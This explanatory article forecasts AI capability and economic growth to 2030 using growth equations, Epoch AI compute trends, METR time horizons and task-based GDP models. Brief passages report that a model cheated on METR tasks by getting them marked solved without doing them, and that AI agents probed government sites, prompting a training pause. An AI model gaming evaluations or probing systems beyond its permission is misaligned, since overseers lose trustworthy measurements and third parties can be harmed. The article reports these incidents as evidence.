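# Forecasting the Economy and Technology of 2030 if AI Progress Is Continuous and Accelerating

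## What the assumption means and what a scenario model does

Economists, AI companies, governments and forecasting groups have tried to work out what the economy and technology of 2030 would look like if artificial intelligence (AI) keeps improving without a break and at a rising pace. Their answers differ widely, sometimes within a single study. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, presents scenarios in which US output in 2030 is anywhere from 1.6% to 32% higher than it would be without AI. Both figures come from the same equations, and they differ because the inputs differ on how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how much of the work it does alone.

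Conditional projections like these start from an assumption about AI and describe what would follow from it. A reader can accept the reasoning while doubting the assumption.

### From Good's argument to growth equations

The feedback idea behind the assumption goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1966) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument includes no estimate of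 how much each round of design adds or how long a round takes.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a toy model that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research behind those doublings. After the first doubling, the digital researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later recast Good's argument as a question about how much cognitive ability is gained by reinvesting a given amount of it.

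Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that weaker AI systems would transform the world before the strongest ones existed, whereas Good's picture might lead a reader to expect little to happen until the decisive machine arrives. Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology comes earlier because it is easier to build, and that a worse version of general AI would already have almost as large an effect. He granted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to this pattern. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, where a modest biological difference came with an enormous difference in what groups could achieve. He still found it weak because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness.

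He also proposed a test, which the research group AI Impacts quotes: world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. That means growth of about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100%. Christiano called this "slow takeoff", though the world economy would be growing faster than at any time in modern history. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will take the name to mean that powerful AI is far off, and that "smooth" would be better. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates that continuous progress can still be fast by comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do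 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, points out that mainstream economists were late to study Good's claim. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reduced the claim to one equation with one parameter for the returns to improvement. Instead of using that parameter, newer models represent chips, algorithms and investment separately.

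### Continuous, accelerating, explosive

Progress is continuous when capability rises without sudden jumps, so that each year's systems fall on a curve through the earlier ones. It accelerates when the growth rate itself rises, which makes doubling times shorter. Steady exponential growth does not count as acceleration, however quick it is. Three invented indexes show the difference:

| Year | Steady (×3 every year) | Accelerating (×3, ×4, ×5, ×6) | Sudden jump in year 4 |
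|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 60 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 360 | 360 |

The steady index doubles every 7.6 months throughout. The accelerating one starts at the same pace and ends with a doubling time of 4.6 months, and each year's multiple is only a little larger than the last. The third column reaches the same 360, but through a thirteenfold jump that no one would have expected from years 0 to 3. After two years the first two columns are at 9 and 12, a gap that noise in an index could easily hide, so it is hard to tell acceleration from steady growth in a short record.

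Whether growth is accelerating also depends on the measure. The logarithm of the steady index is a straight line, which grows more slowly in percentage terms every year. Ord notes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, so a claim that AI capability is accelerating needs to specify a measure, such as the length of task a system can complete.

Good's loop fits into one line of mathematics. Let *A* stand for the level of AI capability, and let its rate of improvement depend on a power of that level:

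*dA/dt = kAʳ*, so that the growth rate is *(dA/dt)/A = kAʳ⁻¹*.

The constant *k* sets the speed of growth and *r* sets the returns. If *r* = 1, the growth rate stays at *k* and capability grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date, *t\* = 1/[k(r − 1)A₀ʳ⁻¹]*, where *A₀* is the starting level. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. For example, if *r* = 2, *k* = 0.1 a year and *A₀* = 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). Growth starts at 10% a year. Capability reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three quarters, and it goes to infinity as *t* approaches ten years.

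Acceleration alone does not produce a singularity. If the middle column of the table continued with factors of 7, 8, 9 and so on, it would reach about 240 million after ten years and would still be finite after any number of years. Ord shows that AI progress could follow this pattern. Improvement comes in rounds (design a system, train it, put it to work on the next). If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. A singularity requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero quickly enough, which is hard to believe given the time it takes to build chip factories and train models.

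Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Something outside the equation must take over before the date of the singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, expect frictions to bend such curves into an S-shape, at a point that nobody yet knows. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, dated its arrival at infinity to Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has studied long-run growth. A projection to 2030 depends less on the asymptote than on whether the curve keeps its shape for four more years.

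"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature. In growth theory, it means growth whose rate keeps rising, which is the meaning that corresponds to acceleration. Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, instead set a threshold of 30% annual growth in the world economy, which would double it every two to three years. The rate since 1900 has been roughly 3%. An economy that grew by exactly 30% a year forever would be explosive by Davidson's definition but not by the one in growth theory.

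Accelerating AI is also a different claim from accelerating GDP. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, includes the sceptic's best historical evidence, which is that US growth stayed at around 2% a year while electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed material life. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that growth has been steady but call this a recent anomaly, since world growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution. The industrial record shows that a technology can advance very fast without changing the growth rate, but we can't infer from it what happens when the technology also does the research.

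### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what would happen if its stated assumptions held. Unlike a forecast, it includes no claim about how likely those assumptions are. Korinek and colleagues state that their three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change) are not predictions, and they assign them no probabilities.

In the three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. If we give them illustrative probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected gain is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32.4, or about 6.7%. Nearly half of that comes from the extreme scenario, which has only a 10% probability. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the expected gain to 9.8%, though nothing in the economic model has changed. The average also doesn't describe any of the three scenarios, and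 it is only as good as the assumption that together they represent everything that could happen. Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles, financial disruption and catastrophe, for instance.

Some criticisms of a scenario model concern how likely each scenario is, and others concern the model's equations. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the plain-language companion to the working paper, reports both kinds from economists who reviewed a draft. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what the data already show. These reviewers disagreed about the scenarios' probabilities. Other reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, or argued that the model may understate how much AI speeds up technology. Changing the probabilities would not answer these objections because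 they concern the equations.

### The chain from computing power to wages

Nearly all the models cover part of the same causal chain. Money buys computing power, which combines with better algorithms to make AI systems more capable. People adopt these systems, which then take over or assist with tasks. Output changes as a result, and wages and jobs change with it.

Analysts multiply growth in investment, in hardware per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms to get growth in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues conservatively put at about tenfold a year. How effective compute translates into ability is much less certain. If every equal step in ability requires another tenfold increase in effective compute, exponential inputs produce only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider anything in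 between possible. Neither case is accelerating progress in the strict sense, which would require the inputs to grow at a rising rate or AI to feed back into its own improvement.

Then people have to use the systems. Even an impressive AI doesn't change the economy if nobody uses it, as Anton Korinek points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Two fractions describe this stage. The diffusion share is the fraction of the work AI could do that people actually use it for. The automation share is the fraction of the work done with AI that AI does alone, rather than by assisting a worker.

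Some made-up numbers show how the links multiply. If AI could do 40% of all tasks by value and the diffusion share is a quarter, AI is used in 10% of tasks. With an automation share of 60%, it does 6% alone and helps a worker with the other 4%. If it cuts the cost of all these tasks by 30%, output rises by roughly 10% × 30% = 3%. Doubling what AI could do, to 80% of tasks, would double the gain, but halving the diffusion share at the same time would cancel the improvement, so AI capability can rise steeply while measured output stays flat.

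For workers, the split between automating and assisting matters as much as the total. In Anthropic's example of a nurse's day, AI might chart a patient's vital signs by itself and help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe the patient. It also creates new work, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed. Whether the nurse's job shrinks or just changes depends on the balance among these tasks. Where jobs disappear, the effect on unemployment depends on how long people take to find work in another occupation.

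The chain can also contain feedback loops. Davidson and colleagues trace two: higher output pays for more computing power, and AI that assists researchers speeds up the next round of AI. The meaning of acceleration in a model depends on whether the model includes these loops. Korinek and colleagues take the path of AI capability as an input, so any acceleration in capability is an assumption, and they state that their model cannot generate a singularity. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, acceleration can be a result, depending on how much research and production AI automates.

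### Reading the economic results

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Results are given either as growth rates or as a percentage gap from GDP without AI, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose GDP starts at 100. If it grows by 2% a year without AI, it reaches 108.2 after four years. If it grows by 4% a year with AI, it reaches 117. Doubling the growth rate makes GDP 8% higher after four years.

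Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 4%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, with labour receiving 60% of income and capital 40%. Labour then contributes 0.6 percentage points of growth and capital 1.2, which leaves 2.2 for TFP. A boom in data centres adds capital, so it can raise GDP growth while TFP barely changes.

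The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Anthropic puts it at about 60% in the United States, and in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues it falls to 45.2%. If the 2030 economy without AI is 100, workers receive 60. With AI, the economy is 132.4 and workers receive 59.8. Workers as a group end up with almost exactly what they would have had without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain.

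The last term, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one task or input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities used when their relative price changes by one percent. If the price of AI work halves relative to that of human work and the elasticity is 2, buyers use four times as much AI work relative to human work, and relative spending on AI doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on AI falls by about 30%.

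Growth depends heavily on how easily AI's output can replace people's. Suppose an economy has two equal halves, one that AI can do and one that only people can do, and AI multiplies the output of its half a hundredfold while the human half stays the same. If the halves are perfect substitutes, total output rises about fiftyfold. At an elasticity of substitution of one, it rises tenfold. At 0.5, it does not quite double, and even unlimited AI output would only double it, because the human half limits the total. If displaced workers moved to the human half and doubled its output, the ceiling would rise to four times the economy's original output.

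Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Davidson and colleagues set it at one, and acknowledge that this rules out the kind of bottleneck just described. Over the longer run, the labour share depends on a similar number, the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. Trammell and Korinek put this at no more than one today, which keeps labour scarce and therefore well paid. If AI pushed it above one across the economy, machines could drive growth by themselves, and the labour share would fall towards zero under almost any standard assumptions. Wages might still rise if total output grew faster than labour's share of it shrank.

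## Extrapolating computing power, capability and investment to 2030

Analysts have past figures for computing power, spending, electricity use and test scores, so they can project these early links of the chain by assuming that past growth continues. The fullest example is *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

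### Fitting a line

Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To extrapolate it, an analyst can fit a line to the logarithms of past values, get the yearly growth factor *g* from the slope, and multiply the latest value by *gᵀ* to estimate the value *T* years later. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. According to Epoch AI, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so it has doubled every five to six months. Small differences in yearly growth compound. Over four and a half years, fourfold growth multiplies the starting value by about 500, and fivefold growth multiplies it by about 1,400.

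The choice of start date for a trend can matter more than how well the line fits the data. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days on a trend line starting in 2019, every 131 days on one starting in 2023, and every 89 days on one starting in 2024. These rates are equivalent to growth of 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, although the three lines use overlapping data from the same record.

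An error band shows how far the data scatter around the chosen line. METR's 95% band for the line from 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. This band doesn't account for the possibility that the line has the wrong shape, and Epoch AI says the full uncertainty is wider than its own 90% bands.

To test whether a trend is bending, analysts compare how well curves of different shapes fit the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a test on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Acceleration is hard to detect for a similar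 reason, since a hyperbola far from that date also looks much like an exponential, and the test used no data from after March 2025.

### What Epoch AI projects for 2030

Epoch AI assumes that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, then checks each input for such a reason.

| Input | Growth per year | Level in 2030 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5× | 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times the 2025 level |
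| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9× | About $200 billion |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1× | About 10 gigawatts (GW) |
| Training text for language models | 2.7× | Beyond the stock of public human text |
| Total capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3× | Equal to 600 million Nvidia H100 chips |

The largest cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI compares the thousandfold rise to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the OpenAI language models of 2019 and 2023. The $200 billion is the price of the chips and the infrastructure around them. A single model would cost less, in the billions, because the same hardware trains and runs many models over its life.

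The growth rates in the first and last rows of the table cannot both continue for long. Compute for the largest run grows about twice as fast as the total stock of chips, so each new run takes a bigger share of that stock. Epoch AI puts the share at 2.5% while a run is in progress and concludes that it has room to grow. If runs still last about two months, as they reportedly do now, these growth rates would take the share to about half by 2030. Epoch AI's totals for 2030 imply a smaller share. Performing 10²⁹ operations in two months would occupy at least 7% of the capacity it projects for Nvidia chips alone, and more in practice, since chips run below their rated speed. The inputs are rough and the two estimates disagree, but under either one, training compute can keep growing faster than the stock of chips for only a few years after 2030.

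The power figure is also at the high end. Epoch AI reports that the largest runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts (MW). At growth of 2.1-fold a year, power draw would rise from 100 MW to about 2.8 GW in four and a half years, and reaching 10 GW would require starting near 350 MW. Epoch AI says that anything beyond the low gigawatts might prove unmanageable by 2030, and it is more confident in "multiple gigawatts" than in ten. It also gives two estimates of the share of world electricity demand that will come from all AI data centres in 2030. The lower estimate, 1.2%, corresponds to growth of about 1.6-fold a year. The higher, 2.4% or 640 terawatt-hours, assumes annual doubling from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023, although that rate would reach 640 terawatt-hours in 2029.

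Epoch AI expects data to change in kind more than any other input. It estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens (word fragments), which developers could plausibly exhaust before 2027. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. Models can also generate their own training data, especially in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of human-written tokens led to trillions of generated ones. Epoch AI does not know how widely the skills learned from generated data carry over to other work, and its projection depends more on that than on the size of the text stock.

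According to Epoch AI, using ten times more compute to train a model has so far cut the compute needed to run it at the same quality by about a factor of ten. A company that uses 100 units of compute to run models and 1 to train them could therefore get the same result with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. As long as this trade-off is available, developers have a reason to keep the two budgets at a similar size, rather than let running models for customers crowd out training, as some observers expected.

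The other arguments that growth will continue are mostly about the trend's persistence. The compute trend has lasted more than 14 years, and the invention of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) did not disturb it. Extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 reasonably well. Spending plans already covered the next generation of clusters, up to 2028. Developers have begun to split training across several data centres, which reduces the power needed at any one site. In 2025 Epoch AI could find no single obstacle large enough to stop growth before 2030, though this doesn't guarantee that growth will last that long. It names three things that could still change the trend: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or power, and AI that automates much of AI research.

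### From compute to capability

Test scores run from 0 to 100%, so Epoch AI extrapolates them with an S-curve rather than a straight line. For each benchmark (a standard set of test problems), it takes the scores of the record-setting models, rescales them so that guessing counts as 0, and fits the curve against the date. On these fits, AI would solve SWE-bench, a set of small real-world software repairs, in 2026. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take people about eight hours, would follow in 2027, and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath could be solved as early as 2027. AI would answer open-ended biology questions by 2030, though the error bands on that forecast are wide.

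Some of this has happened earlier than expected. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts at the four RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor had not mastered.

The method cannot predict progress on a skill until scores on it start to rise. In September 2025, Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help, though it thought AI might plausibly do this before 2030. Genewein and colleagues already list AI-written mathematics from 2026, including hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Because its method can miss such skills, Epoch AI describes its projections as a minimum. That seems right for what AI will be able to do in a test, but less clearly right for how much people will benefit from it.

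Epoch AI expects AI assistants to raise the productivity of desk-based research by at least 10–20% by 2030, a figure taken from trials in which programmers used 2023 tools. It expects software and mathematics to gain most because their experiments run on computers. But the medicines that regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, and better AI would not shorten clinical trials much under present rules. For the wider economy, Epoch AI calculates that doubling output in half of all tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 6–10%, and doubling it in a tenth of them would raise GDP by 1–2%. It gives no dates for these gains because the timing depends on how quickly firms adopt the systems.

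### The inputs in 2026

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year (11-fold before rounding). In their estimate, computing per dollar rises 1.5-fold each year, spending rises 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve enough to need a third as much compute for the same result. The first two factors multiply to about 3.8, close to the fourfold yearly growth in compute used for training runs. A newer estimate of the algorithmic factor is 6 instead of 3, which would raise the total to more than 22-fold a year. Over four years the two totals differ by a factor of 16, so the projection depends most on algorithmic progress, which is also the hardest input to observe directly.

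Prices have fallen faster than these factors imply. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score drops 5- to 10-fold a year, or 13-fold in a 2026 study. They estimate that the underlying cost of computing falls fourfold a year. Competition and better ways of serving models explain part of the gap, but neither can keep cutting prices below cost. A job that costs $1,000 in January 2027 would cost $16 in January 2030 if its price falls fourfold a year, in line with computing costs, and 46 cents if it falls 13-fold a year.

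Capital spending has grown rapidly, but by less than 2.5-fold a year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the total 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. These totals include warehouses and offices as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to spending on AI chips. The largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had a power capacity of about 946 MW in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the capacity of the largest site grew 2.1-fold a year from there, it would pass 10 GW around the end of 2029. That is consistent with Epoch AI's projection, provided that one training run uses the whole site.

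To measure overall capability, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If it rises by 14 to 16 points a year, it would reach 214 to 220 in January 2030. That further gain of about 50 points would be twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The index has no natural unit, so we cannot infer from the projected score which jobs AI could do or how much GDP would change.

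### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons are popular with forecasters because their unit, hours of human work, does mean something outside the test. The current METR suite has about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* is just under 12 hours. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its numbers from METR's data file in October 2026, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.6, at which Opus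 4.6 would still succeed on about 30% of tasks that take a person 48 hours.

Metavert also gives a 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR attributes most of this uncertainty to the choice of tasks. Excluding public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model is unusually good at the RE-Bench problems. Better results can also lower the estimated horizon. When METR's analyst assumed that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit those failures. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had a smaller effect, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

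The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the task suite as contrived and the sample of people as small and drawn from METR's own peers. If METR's people are twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, every horizon is double what it should be, but the growth rate is unaffected. If the errors are mainly in the estimates for the longest tasks, the growth rate is wrong as well. METR's analyst suspects that the times for the longest tasks are overestimates.

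A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone, as METR (2026) warned in a note on common misreadings. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Horizons for other kinds of work can be much longer or shorter, but the growth is not limited to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions and mathematics contests were also doubling every two to six months.

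### Sixteen hours, projected to January 2030

METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. It added this warning on 8 May 2026, the day it posted a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The projection here starts from an assumed horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, the limit of what METR can reliably measure, and runs 46 months, to January 2030. It counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

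| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Doublings by January 2030 | Horizon in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 6.6 | 1,500 hours, about nine months of work |
| 4 months | Close to METR's trend since 2023 | 11.5 | 46,000 hours, about 23 years of work |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 15.8 | 880,000 hours, over 400 years of work |

The starting point matters much less than the slope. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8 hours, every entry in the last column halves, equivalent to a delay of one doubling time. Requiring higher reliability lowers the forecast more. The horizon at 80% success was 70 minutes in February 2026, and if it doubles every four months, it will reach about two years of work in January 2030 instead of 23.

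The table is also based on a fixed doubling time, which rules out acceleration. Suppose instead that the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and the horizon would go to infinity in July 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, only eight fit in before January 2030, and the horizon reaches about two years by then.

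Task length stops being a meaningful measure at the top of the range. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Few projects could keep one person busy for 23 years and still pass that test, and none could for 400 years. The 89-day row is better read as a sign that the measure would have stopped working some years before 2030, probably because AI could by then do nearly any well-specified software task of the kind METR uses.

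### Acceleration or a single step

The doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the window moves later. A steadily accelerating trend would produce this pattern, but so would a trend that steepened once, around 2024, and has been straight since. The two lead to very different forecasts for 2030, because the doubling time would keep shortening only if the trend is steadily accelerating.

The ECI data fit a single step up in the rate of progress better than continuous acceleration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 data show a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was about 16. Any sizeable acceleration should have shown up in these numbers after two years. A constant gain in points is also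 compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. If the horizon doubles three times a year while the ECI gains 15 points, each doubling corresponds to 5 points, and neither series is accelerating in the strict sense.

METR's record cannot settle the matter, partly because its revisions have been large enough to look like a change in trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The latest estimates are even less certain. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it often cheated by getting tasks marked as solved without doing them as intended. Counting those attempts as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71, and counting them as successes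 gives more than 270. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The lowest implies that horizons did not grow at all after February 2026, and the highest implies that they doubled about once a month.

Some evidence points the other way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a separate series, in which models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes in September 2026, about three years earlier than forecast. However, the same model's ECI score was on trend. The horizon estimate is also imprecise, because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the no-reasoning suite, and a single result far above the trend line could be a one-time jump as easily as the start of a steeper curve.

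A one-time step has a plausible cause. Epoch AI notes that having a model reason at length was an inefficient use of compute until late 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for it. Moving compute into this kind of training can give a large gain while its share of the budget is small, but the share cannot keep multiplying once it is comparable to everything else. Growth would then depend on the total budget again and return towards its older, slower pace, perhaps before 2030, unless another such method turns up or AI starts to speed up the research. On present evidence, four months is a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time, and neither the ECI nor METR's data justify assuming a further speed-up.

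### What could bend the curves

Money looks like the tightest limit. If the $725 billion of planned spending in 2026 grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass $28 trillion in 2030, about the size of the whole US economy. Even at 2026's growth rate of 77%, it would exceed $7 trillion. Growth in total investment therefore has to slow before the end of the decade, though spending on the single largest cluster could keep rising for longer as companies concentrate their chips.

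AI company revenue has grown about threefold a year, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that investors will get their money back. But Epoch AI also gives a precedent for slower returns. Investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999, and online sales took about a decade to catch up. Although the investors of 1999 were right about the web, many lost their money in the crash that began in 2000.

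Progress would slow but continue if spending stopped growing. Under Genewein and colleagues' growth factors, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, instead of 11. If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, the doubling time would lengthen from four months to 6.4 months. Had spending levelled off in March 2026, the horizon in January 2030 would be about 14 months of work instead of 23 years. The slowdown could be greater if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that they do.

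Electricity limits where companies can build and how fast. Few power plants generate 10 GW, so a run of that size would almost certainly draw on several sites. Epoch AI identifies solar power with batteries and off-grid gas turbines as quick ways to add supply. These raise costs, but with them a power shortage is more likely to delay the trend by a year or two than to end it. The scarcest component limits chip production. An AI chip needs high-speed memory stacked beside the processor, so if memory output lags, extra processors can't be used.

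Developers can also pause training deliberately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI stopped training its newest models until it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

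A single pause delays exponential growth without changing its later rate. If the whole industry stopped for three months and then carried on at the old rate, a projection of 23 years of work for January 2030 would fall to about 14, a much smaller change than the one between any two rows of the table above. Pauses at one or two companies delay the frontier by less, since their competitors keep training. Pauses would lower the growth rate only if they became frequent, or if the safeguards that developers add permanently slowed each round of training. They can also leave progress unrecorded, because METR's series covers only public models and omits any system that a company trains but decides not to release.

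## Task-based models of output, wages and jobs

To predict how AI's capabilities will affect economic output, economists divide all work into tasks, estimate how much AI lowers the cost of each one, and add up the savings.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Suppose firms spend 1% of GDP on reviewing contracts, and a new tool cuts the cost of a review by 20%. The economy can now produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.2%. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that multiplying an activity's share of GDP by its cost saving gives the correct TFP gain for small changes in any efficient economy, however complicated the links between its industries. Firms will reassign staff and budgets once reviews are cheaper, but small reassignments add almost nothing to the gain if firms were already using both as well as they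 could.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. Acemoglu calculates the TFP gain using only the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table of published estimates from the asset manager Apollo's Academy, gives his result as 0.7% over ten years. A 30% saving on a little over 2% of all spending would produce that gain. The table attributes the small gain to narrow task coverage, slow diffusion and limited reorganisation of firms.

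The theorem allows for a large effect from AI, but anyone who expects one has to say whether it comes from a larger share of tasks or a larger saving. The theorem covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, so economists have to add the effect of faster research separately.

### The Anthropic Institute's equation

Korinek and colleagues start from the same theorem. To a first approximation, they write the gain in TFP as

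*ΔTFP ≈ s × m × d × a*

Here *m* is the share of the economy's work that AI affects, with each task weighted by the wages people earned from it in 2024, the last year before the use of language models spread. The diffusion share is *d*. The gain *a* is the fall in a task's cost when people use AI for it, measured on a logarithmic scale, where 0.45 means a 36% reduction. Multiplying by the labour share *s*, 60%, converts a share of wages into a share of all spending, since the other 40% pays for capital.

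In the substantial scenario, at the start of 2030, AI affects 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that work, and the gain is 0.45. TFP then rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. Whether AI does a task alone or helps a worker doesn't change this total, because the cost saving is the same.

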